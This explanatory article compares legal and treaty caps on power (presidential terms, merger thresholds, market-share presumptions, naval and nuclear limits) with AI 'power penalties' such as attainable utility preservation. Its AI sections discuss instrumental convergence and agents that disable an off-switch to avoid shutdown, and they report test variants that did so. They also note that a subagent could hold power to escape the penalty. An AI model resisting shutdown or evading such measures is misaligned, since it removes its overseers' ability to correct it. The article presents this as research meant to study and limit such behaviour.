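# Caps on power in human institutions and what they imply for penalizing AI power

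## What counts as a cap on power, in law and in an AI's objective

A cap on power is a rule that limits how much of some form of power an actor may hold, or for how long. Many constitutions limit the number of terms a president may serve. Competition law requires companies to report large mergers before completing them, and commodity regulators limit how many contracts one trader may hold. Some countries have limited how much land a family may own, and in 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. The people, firms and states under such rules often want more than the rules allow, and much of the history of these caps is about how they have tried to get it.

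AI safety researchers have proposed a similar limit for AI systems, called a power penalty. It is a term in a system's objective that lowers the system's score as its measured power grows or changes. People compare power penalties with caps in human institutions because both try to limit a capable actor that gains from getting around the limit. Human institutions have far more experience with such actors than AI researchers do, but the differences between a statute and a term in an objective may limit which lessons carry over.

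### The five parts of a cap

A full description of a cap names the actor it binds, the measure (a countable quantity), the limit on that measure, the body that checks compliance, and the consequence of a breach. The table gives these parts for five caps. The presidential row follows the amendment's text in *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), from the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the US Constitution. The merger threshold comes from the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026).

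| Cap | Actor | Measure | Limit | Checking body | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-term US presidency | Any person | Elections to the presidency | Two | The text names none | The text names none |
| US merger filing duty | Buyer and seller | Value of the shares or assets the buyer would hold | $133.9 million in 2026 | Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | Civil penalty for each day |
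| US commodity position limit | One trader | Contracts in one commodity | A fixed number for each commodity | The exchange and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Order to cut the position; fine |
| Indian land ceiling | Usually a family | Acres, adjusted for the quality of the land | 10 to 18 acres of the best irrigated land in the 1972 national guidelines | State revenue officials | The surplus passes to the state for redistribution |
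| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A signatory state | Tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain | No inspectorate; the other signatories watch | No penalty; rivals may leave the treaty and build |

A cap's effect depends on what it measures. The Twenty-Second Amendment limits how many times a person can be elected president, rather than how many years they can serve. The limit drops from two elections to one for a person who has already served more than two years of a term that somebody else won, so a vice president who takes over with two years or less remaining can serve about ten years in all. Congress rejected a broader draft under which a former president covered by the bar could not "be chosen or serve as President". According to the Constitution Annotated, the adopted wording would not stop a twice-elected president from returning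 to the office by succession from the vice presidency. Whether such a person may become vice president depends on a disputed reading of the Twelfth Amendment. As of 2022, nobody had needed to apply the rule.

The merger duty is far more explicit about procedure. Under the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, a buyer may not complete a covered acquisition until both sides have filed with the Federal Trade Commission and the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and then waited for a set period. The duty covers deals above $535.5 million whatever the size of the companies, and deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million only if the companies are large enough. The Commission revises these amounts every year in line with gross national product; the $133.9 million threshold began as $50 million. According to the law firm Bracewell's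 *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, the penalty for breach was $53,088 a day in early 2026 and was expected to rise. At that rate, a year of violation would cost about $19.4 million, which is about 14% of the value of a $134 million deal but only 0.2% of a $10 billion deal.

The other three caps in the table limit physical or financial quantities, and each needed a rule for what to count before anyone could apply it. India's guidelines allowed 54 acres of dry land but only 10 to 18 acres of the best irrigated land, so an official had to classify a field before applying the limit. The naval treaty needed an agreed definition of a ship's displacement. A position limit has to specify which contracts count as being in the same commodity.

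### Ceilings, thresholds, time limits and charges

Caps also differ in what happens when an actor reaches the limit. A hard ceiling forbids anything beyond it. The 1922 treaty, for example, limited the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships. A notification threshold forbids nothing by itself. A company may buy another for $200 million, and breaks the law only if it fails to file or completes the purchase too early. A time limit restricts how long someone holds power but not how much they hold, so a president has the same legal powers in the last month of a second term as in the first month of the first.

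A graduated charge permits any amount but charges more for larger amounts. The filing fee for US mergers works this way. For 2026, the Federal Trade Commission set it at $35,000 for deals under $189.6 million, with four intermediate steps up to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more. The fee's deterrent effect is negligible because it never exceeds about 0.06 percent of the deal's value.

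Hard ceilings, notification thresholds and smooth charges give actors different reasons to evade. Under a ceiling or threshold, an actor has a reason to keep the measured amount just below a known number, but an actor already well below it has no reason to evade. A smooth charge gives an actor of any size a reason to shrink whatever the measure counts, because each uncounted unit lowers the charge.

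### Why an artificial agent might gain from power

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Much of the work on power concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a reward function assigns a number to each situation and the agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with money, information, working hardware and time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the stock examples of fetching coffee and making paperclips. An agent can do neither after somebody switches it off, so staying on helps with both. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which some intermediate aims serve a very wide range of final aims. Tarsney observes that many of the proposed examples, including self-preservation,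 acquiring resources and keeping options open, fall under the heading of power.

The usual technical definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes most of it away. For an agent in state $s$ they write

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

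Here $R$ is one possible reward function, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onward if $R$ were its goal. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot change that reward. The fraction in front rescales the total to the size of a single step's reward.

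Suppose, for example, that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck forever in one state, as it would be after a shutdown, gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. The calculation doesn't refer to any particular goal, and the average rises only because the agent has more states to choose from.

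Turner and colleagues then proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Roughly, the symmetry holds where one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything on another branch, plus something more. Many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have this structure, with shutdown as the branch with fewer options.

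Researchers dispute how much this predicts about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe also requires that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this. Tarsney defends the basic claim in a more general mathematical setting but also proves a limit on it. An agent will often face options that no suitable notion of power can rank, and in those cases the claim predicts nothing unless we know the agent's goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute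 or nearly absolute power.

The case for a power penalty needs only the modest claim that more power raises the reward an agent can collect on its task. If that is true, the penalty can change which action is best, whether or not the agent would otherwise have come close to causing a catastrophe. Thorstad's objection is relevant to how much harm the penalty would prevent, and so to how much performance is worth giving up for it.

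### Power penalties and the AUP formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list "power aversion" among the field's open problems, and describe it as giving models an incentive to avoid power, or to avoid gaining more than they need. They suggest that some models could estimate how much power other agents hold and penalize those that gain too much. Models could also predict, before an agent starts a task, what types and amounts of power the task requires, or a model could have an intrinsic aversion to power. They add that some people will want systems that acquire power, because such systems are more useful to whoever deploys them.

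The best-developed formula is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. Their first concern was side effects. Designers make mistakes when they write reward functions, and an agent that breaks expensive equipment while pursuing a faulty one has done damage that a later correction cannot undo. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals will tend to preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too, even if nobody has written the correct one down. In simplified notation, this is the averaged version of the formula from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*:

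$$\text{AUP score}(a)=R(a)-\lambda\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|U_i(a)-U_i(\varnothing)\big|.$$

The first term, $R(a)$, is the task reward for taking action $a$ in the agent's current state. There are $n$ other goals, called auxiliary goals. $U_i(a)$ is the attainable value of auxiliary goal $i$ after action $a$, meaning the most reward the agent could then collect if it switched to that goal. $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Each term of the sum is the size of the change in one attainable value compared with doing nothing, and dividing by $n$ gives the average. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of average change.

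In an invented example, a warehouse robot's task is to deliver parcels. It has two auxiliary goals, tidying shelves and charging vehicles, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable value, tidying | Attainable value, charging | Average change | AUP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver by the normal route | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Take control of the other robots | 8 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
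| Drive through the shelving | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

On task reward alone, the robot would take over the other robots or wreck the shelves. With a penalty weight between about 0.55 and 10, the normal route scores best. Below that range the drastic actions score higher, and above it the robot does best by standing still.

In the terms used for legal caps, AUP is a graduated charge. It applies to the agent whose objective contains it, and it reduces that agent's reward according to the average size of the changes in attainable value. It sets no ceiling, and the check is a calculation within the training process rather than a review by a separate body. The measure covers only what the agent itself could achieve, so one objection is that a subagent, a second AI system that the agent builds or directs, could hold the power instead. AUP also differs slightly from a tax on power as Turner, Smith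 and colleagues define power. An action that adds 6 to one attainable value and takes 6 from another leaves average ability unchanged, yet AUP penalizes both changes.

AUP deliberately penalizes gains as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, avoiding shutdown raises nearly every attainable value, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Comparing the results of an action with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline were a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt would have a reason to put the vase back on the belt afterwards. AUP therefore compares acting with doing nothing from the current state at each step.

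The one-step comparison can still miss a delayed effect, as in an off-switch example from Turner and colleagues. The only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, the value in their experiments, disabling the switch at once gives an attainable value of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. Their remedy was to compare the two options several steps ahead.

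### Tests from 2019 to 2022

The first tests, by Turner and colleagues in 2019, used five gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each had its own trap, such as a person in the agent's path or a crate that the agent could push irretrievably into a corner. An ordinary agent fell into three of the traps, while AUP with the look-ahead comparison avoided all five. A variant that penalized only losses and a version without the look-ahead both disabled the off-switch. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one test as few as five were enough.

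In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and counted disturbance to existing patterns of green cells as the side effect. In the task with the most random activity, AUP earned 111 percent of the reward of the same learning algorithm without a penalty, with 39 percent of the side effects. It did less well in other tasks, removing only about a quarter of the side effects in one, and cutting them to 63 percent but earning less reward in another. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

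Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), collected these results. It acknowledges that it offers a way to reduce an agent's impact but no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the attainable values with scores from a group of overseers. All of this work is experimental research, and none of it describes a deployed product that uses such a penalty.

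## Market share and concentration indices as measures of market power

Competition law tries to limit market power, a company's ability to hold its prices above, or its quality below, the level that competition would produce. Nobody can observe that ability directly, because they would have to know what the company would charge if it had stronger rivals. Regulators and courts therefore rely on market shares, which they can calculate once they have decided which companies to count.

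### Market power, size and share

Economists often define market power as the ability to charge more than marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. By that definition, nearly every business has some. Monopoly power, which a plaintiff must prove under the US law against monopolization, requires much more. According to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), a firm has monopoly power if it could maximize its profit by charging substantially more than the competitive price. Even then, the monopoly is legal if the firm won and kept it by outcompeting its rivals.

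A small company can have a great deal of market power. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* studies American dialysis clinics. Patients visit these clinics several times a week, so they choose from those close to home. A local market may consist of two clinics worth only $3 million to $5 million each, and if one buys the other, competition ends. Medicare, a federal health insurance program, sets most of the prices, so the buyer uses its new power by letting quality fall.

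A high share can also overstate power. A company that supplies 80 percent of a market can't keep its prices high if other firms can enter quickly and undercut it. US courts therefore look for barriers to entry as well as a dominant share.

Plaintiffs can try to prove monopoly power without using market shares, but they rarely succeed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that high profits and a growing number of ads on its free apps showed the power of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The court answered that high profits can also come from good management or risky investments that paid off, and that the FTC's experts had not examined those explanations. More ads would make an app worse if nothing else changed, but over the same years Meta had added features and made the ads more relevant.

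### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

A single share describes one firm. To describe a whole market, competition agencies use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in it:

$$\text{HHI}=s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots+s_n^2.$$

A monopolist has 100 percent of its market, so the HHI is 100², or 10,000. With ten equal firms it is 10 × 10², or 1,000, and with three it is about 3,333. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four equal firms produce an HHI of 2,500, but if one has 70 percent of the market and the others have 10 percent each, the HHI is 5,200.

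When firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, the terms $a^2$ and $b^2$ drop out and $(a+b)^2$ replaces them, so the index rises by

$$(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2=2ab.$$

A merger between two of the ten equal firms adds 2 × 10 × 10, or 200 points, and brings the HHI to 1,200. A merger between two of the three equal firms adds about 2,200 points and brings it to about 5,560. Because the increase is twice the product of the two shares, a large firm's purchase of a very small one barely raises the index. A firm with 40 percent of a market adds 80 points when it buys a rival with 1 percent.

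### Deciding which rivals to count

A firm's market share depends on how the market is defined, and defining it is often the hardest part of a case. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. du Pont* (1956) that a product's market includes the alternatives that buyers find "reasonably interchangeable" with it. But almost any product can replace almost any other to some degree, and the phrase doesn't specify how close a substitute must be to count.

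Analysts usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one firm controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it would profit most by raising the price significantly above the competitive level, commonly by about 5 percent. If too many buyers would switch to something outside the group, the analysts add the closest substitute and repeat the test. The market is the smallest group of products that passes the test.

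The court in the Meta case illustrated the test with pencils and pens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pencil sells for $1 and costs 60 cents to make, which leaves 40 cents toward the factory and other fixed costs. Raising the price to $1.05 leaves 45 cents. At the old price, 100 pencils contribute $40 toward fixed costs, and at the new price 89 pencils contribute slightly more. The increase is therefore profitable if buyers cut their purchases by less than about 11 percent. If they would cut them by 20 percent and buy pens instead, the increase would be unprofitable, so pens belong in the same market as pencils.

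The way a market is defined can greatly change a firm's share. If a company makes 60 million of the 100 million pencils sold each year, it has 60 percent of the pencil market. If the market also includes the 200 million pens sold each year, the company's share is 20 percent. Its contribution to the HHI falls from 3,600 to 400 points, although its sales, its prices and its customers' alternatives have not changed.

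### The Cellophane fallacy

The du Pont case concerned cellophane, a transparent wrapping film. Du Pont made nearly 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane accounted for less than 20 percent of all flexible packaging. Because buyers moved readily between cellophane and other wrappings, the Supreme Court treated all flexible packaging as the market and ruled for du Pont.

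This reasoning is flawed because buyers were responding to the price du Pont had already set. Suppose the only maker of a film can produce each roll for $1, and its yearly sales, in thousands of rolls, are 300 minus 100 times the price in dollars. At a competitive price of $1, it sells 200,000 rolls and makes no profit. Raising the price by 5 percent reduces sales by only 2.5 percent and gives the firm a profit of $9,750, so the film passes the test as a market of its own. The firm's profit is highest at a price of $2, where it sells 100,000 rolls and makes $100,000. If it then raises the price by another 5 percent, its sales fall by 10 percent and its profit falls to $99,000.

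The firm has already doubled the competitive price to $2, and it stopped there because a further increase would not be profitable. An analyst who started from $2 would conclude that other wrappings prevent the firm from raising its price, and would count them as rivals. Lawyers call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy. Any monopolist that has set its most profitable price will look constrained by substitutes in the same way.

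The remedy is to start from the competitive price, but in a monopoly case nobody knows that price, and much of the case is about finding it. This is less of a problem in merger cases, where the question is mainly whether a deal will make matters worse than they are now, and the current price is usually a sensible starting point for answering it.

### The Meta case

In 2020 the FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and argued that Facebook and Instagram's only competitors in it were Snapchat and a little-used app called MeWe. Meta wanted the court to include at least TikTok and YouTube in the market too.

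Chief Judge James Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked the phone use of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut their time there by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the same people's time before the payments, so a ratio above 1 means people turned to an app more than their habits would predict. Among people paid to use Instagram less, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube and 2.1 for Snapchat, which the FTC counted as a rival.

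Events outside the experiment supported the same conclusion. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while use in List's comparison group, a weighted average of other countries, had not changed. The apps had also become more alike. By 2025 Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on content from friends.

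Boasberg acknowledged that none of this evidence measured how users would respond to a 5 percent fall in quality, the version of the test that suits a free product. A ban removes an app entirely, and List's payments lasted only four weeks. But the findings were consistent, and the FTC had offered no data of its own on switching. Meta had also spent about $4 billion in a year on Reels, the short-video feature it launched to compete with TikTok, which would have made little sense if TikTok posed no threat.

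The FTC raised the Cellophane fallacy, arguing that if Meta had already made its apps worse than competition would allow, users would look readier to leave than they would be in a competitive market. Boasberg's best answer was that this could not explain movement from TikTok to Facebook. A degraded Facebook should attract fewer users when TikTok goes offline, so a Meta monopoly would make those figures too low. He also noted that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17 to 26 percent less, whereas users who saw no advertisements used it only 7 percent more. His argument that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopoly is weaker, because the FTC would have to define the market to prove that Meta is one.

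Meta's share was too low for a monopoly in a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and the court found that the FTC would still have lost if YouTube had been left out.

| Apps counted | Source of the figures | What they count | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok, YouTube | Trial exhibits | Time spent | About 30% |
| The same without YouTube | FTC's expert | Time spent | 54% |
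| The same without YouTube | FTC's expert | Monthly users | 59% |
| The same without YouTube | FTC's expert | Daily users | 62% |
| The same without YouTube | Outside data that Meta uses | Time spent | 42% |
| The same without YouTube | Outside data that Meta uses | Daily users | 56% |

The court preferred to measure share by time spent, since most people use several of these apps and counting users makes the apps' shares more alike. It acknowledged that time exaggerates the importance of video, because watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph. Lower courts have generally required a share of 70 to 80 percent to find monopoly power, and the Supreme Court has never found it below 75 percent, though no fixed share makes a firm a monopolist. Meta's share of time was also falling, from 58 percent in 2022 to 54 percent in 2025, by estimates that include TikTok but not YouTube.

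The date at which the market was assessed mattered as much as its boundary. The statute the FTC used required it to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the judgment, in November 2025. Boasberg accepted that social networking may have been a separate market when Meta bought the two companies, and even when the FTC sued. The FTC has appealed to the D.C. Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have opposed the appeal, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the agency was still pressing the court to revive the case in October 2026.

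### The concentration lines in the merger guidelines

Market shares carry more legal weight in merger cases. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a merger is presumptively illegal if it gives one firm an undue share of a market and significantly increases concentration. The merging companies can rebut this "structural presumption" with evidence, but they lose if they offer none. The FTC and the Justice Department publish guidelines on when they will apply the presumption. The guidelines do not bind the courts, although judges often cite them.

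The DOJ and FTC have twice changed the thresholds above which they presume a merger harmful. From 1982 to 2010, they presumed harm if a merger left the HHI above 1,800 and raised it by more than 100 points, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. The 2010 guidelines raised the thresholds to 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), but still listed many deals below them as worth scrutiny, such as those adding more than 100 points in a market between 1,500 and 2,500. In 2023 the agencies returned to 1,800 and 100. They also began to presume harm if the merging firms' combined share exceeds 30 percent and the HHI rises by more than 100 points, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*.

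For markets of equal firms, the effect of the 2023 change is easy to calculate.

| Equal firms before two merge | HHI after | Rise | Presumption under 2010 lines | Presumption under 2023 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 200 | No | No |
| 8 | 1,563 | 313 | No | No |
| 7 | 1,837 | 408 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 2,222 | 556 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 2,800 | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 5,556 | 2,222 | Yes | Yes |

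The 30 percent test covers mergers in some markets that fall below the HHI threshold. If a firm with 28 percent of the market buys one with 3 percent, and every other firm has 1 percent, the HHI after the merger is only 1,030, but the buyer has 31 percent and the HHI has risen by 168 points.

The agencies gave little evidence for the new thresholds. They wrote that experience and evidence since 2010 had persuaded them that the older thresholds better reflected the law and the risk to competition. Their note explaining this cites earlier guidelines and court decisions, but no study of what happened after mergers above or below the thresholds. ITIF, a technology policy institute, disputes that such evidence supported the change in *Merger Guidelines Memoranda Opening Blunder by Trump Administration* (2025).

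Wollmann's dialysis research supports the general idea that concentration can do harm. After purchases too small to require a premerger filing raised the local HHI by more than about 500 points, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent, and their hospitalization rate rose 4 points from a base of 64 percent. But results for increases above about 500 points don't show whether the presumption should begin at 100 or 200, and dialysis markets have unusually clear boundaries.

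The lower thresholds have had some success in court. Wohlleben recounts in *The Structural Presumption* (2025) that, in the case over the proposed merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, the companies' economist called the new thresholds "unreasonably low" and used the 2010 ones, and the judge disagreed. It is harder to say how many outcomes the change has affected. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that almost all the opinions citing the new guidelines did so for basic propositions that earlier versions also contained.

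The change of administration in 2025 did not restore the higher thresholds. That February, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect, arguing that constant turnover undermines the agencies' credibility. The Department of Justice also kept them "until further notice". Ferguson's memo allowed for targeted revisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still describes the 2023 guidelines and their lower thresholds as shaping merger review.

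### Arguments over share-based presumptions

Critics of these presumptions argue that a company with a better or cheaper product gains share by taking customers from its rivals, so a rule against high shares would penalize the firms that serve buyers best. This objection is weaker against the merger presumption, which applies only when a firm combines with a competitor and leaves it free to grow past a 30 percent share on its own.

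Critics also argue that new entrants constrain a market leader whatever its share, and that shares describe the past. TikTok, for example, arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by 2025, yet Boasberg's 2021 and 2022 rulings in the Meta case did not mention it. After the 2025 judgment, Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) advised companies facing antitrust review, especially technology companies, to gather evidence that their current shares do not predict future competition. But one successful entrant doesn't show that entrants usually appear, and the dialysis patients suffered soon after the purchases, before any new clinic had restored competition.

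The main defense of the presumption is practical. The Department of Justice calls it "highly administrable", and the Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026) describes defenders who add that it makes the law more predictable for businesses. The Meta case shows how long the alternative can take. It lasted nearly five years and involved more than six weeks of testimony and thousands of documents, and the market changed during the litigation. With a presumption, a regulator can start from a few figures, and the companies must produce evidence to overcome them. The more concentrated the market, the stronger that evidence must be. Such a rule will stop some harmless mergers, and *Guideline 1* does not estimate how many. Critics object that the presumption shifts a heavy burden onto companies based on thin or speculative evidence of harm.

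A market-share threshold saves less work than it seems to, because a regulator has to define the market before it can calculate a share. A company that can't dispute the 30 percent threshold can still argue for a wider market, as Meta did, to lower its calculated share. Regulators can likewise benefit from a narrower market. The two sides can also disagree about whether a share below 30 percent is enough. Several state attorneys general have invoked the presumption against a merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, claiming that the combined company would have roughly 27 percent or more of key markets in film distribution and basic cable. Although 27 percent is below the threshold, the Supreme Court said in 1963 only that 30 percent was clearly enough, and declined to specify a minimum.

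## How navies, nuclear powers and banks reshaped what was counted

A company facing a market-share test can argue about which products belong in the market, or it can accept the definition and change what it builds or owns. The second response is substitution, in which the actor stays within a cap but shifts its effort to whatever the cap doesn't count. For example, a navy that has used up its battleship tonnage can build cruisers.

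A cap can work even though substitution is legal. If the substitute gives the actor less power than what it replaces, the cap has reduced the actor's power somewhat. But some substitutes give nearly as much power as the original, and a few are more dangerous.

### Warships under the Washington and London treaties

Five naval powers signed the Washington treaty in 1922 to end a race to build battleships. It limited Japan's tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 60 percent of America's or Britain's, and France's and Italy's to a third each.

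| Type of ship | Total tons, US and Britain (each) | Total tons, Japan | Total tons, France and Italy (each) | Limit per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 35,000 tons; 16-inch guns |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 tons, with an exception for two ships of up to 33,000; 8-inch guns |
| Cruisers and smaller warships | No limit | No limit | No limit | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns |

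A warship can weigh thousands of tons more when it leaves port than when it returns, so the signatories had to agree on how to weigh one. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans. Two cruisers could both count as 10,000 tons even if one carried 1,000 tons more oil and could sail much farther. Guns and armor counted, so designers looked for lighter hulls and engines to leave more weight for them.

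The treaty set no total for cruisers. Its limit of 10,000 tons per ship was high enough for Britain to keep its newest cruisers, which were larger than almost any others afloat. All five navies then began building cruisers up to that limit. Britain and Australia built 13 cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, Japan began eight, and the US Congress authorized 23 in acts of 1924 and 1929. These ships could not replace battleships in a major battle, since an 8-inch shell weighed about 260 pounds and a 16-inch shell about 2,000. But they were good at raiding and protecting trade, and the competition in cruisers continued until the next treaty.

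The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan. It counted cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy, and allowed the United States 18 of these, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan responded with the Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and so counted as light. Its designers made sure the navy could later replace these with ten 8-inch guns, which it did in 1939 and 1940, after Japan had left the treaties. The United States answered with light cruisers that also had fifteen guns and weighed nearly 10,000 tons. Classifying cruisers by gun size had led both navies to build light cruisers as big as heavy ones.

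Japan also designed smaller ships to fall outside the treaty limits. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it out of the total. The London treaty then counted carriers of any size, and the *Ryūjō* lost its advantage before it was finished. The London treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan built torpedo boats just below that limit and gave them the weapons of a much larger vessel, which made them top-heavy. In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm, and 100 of its 113 crew died.

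Germany was bound by a different treaty, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which allowed it six old battleships and limited any replacement to 10,000 tons. The Allies expected this limit to produce slow ships for coastal defense. Germany instead designed the *Deutschland*, with six 11-inch guns, diesel engines and a very long range. It had heavier guns than any cruiser and could outrun nearly every battleship. Only a few battlecruisers were both faster and more powerful. In response, France began building two fast battleships of 26,500 tons. The tonnage limit kept Germany from building a full-sized battleship, but did little to stop it from building a ship that could threaten trade across the Atlantic.

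### Nuclear launchers, warheads and bombers

The 1972 SALT I agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union included a five-year freeze on missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine missile tubes. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines. Each side could count silos and submarines fairly well by satellite, but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The freeze did not limit warheads or bombers.

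Both countries then fitted their missiles with several warheads, each of which could strike a different target. By the late 1970s, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. Those 1,046 launchers carried roughly 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union later put up to ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles, or up to 3,080 in total.

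The United States had tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1968 and begun deploying them in 1970, before SALT I, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The SALT I freeze then ruled out the alternative of building more launchers but left extra warheads unrestricted.

In one respect, missiles with several warheads were worse than the single-warhead missiles they replaced. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, so striking first leaves it worse off. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can destroy five. A country that fears such an attack has more reason to launch its missiles early, and the number of launchers does not measure this danger.

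Later treaties counted warheads as well. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually mounted on them.

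Neither country keeps its bombers loaded from day to day, so counting the weapons aboard would have given a total near zero. The treaty instead counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 50 B-52s would count as 50 warheads but could deliver 1,000 weapons. The limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers kept this gap from growing very large, because each additional bomber took a place that a missile could have filled.

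Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the deployed-warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the central limits for one more year, without verification. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

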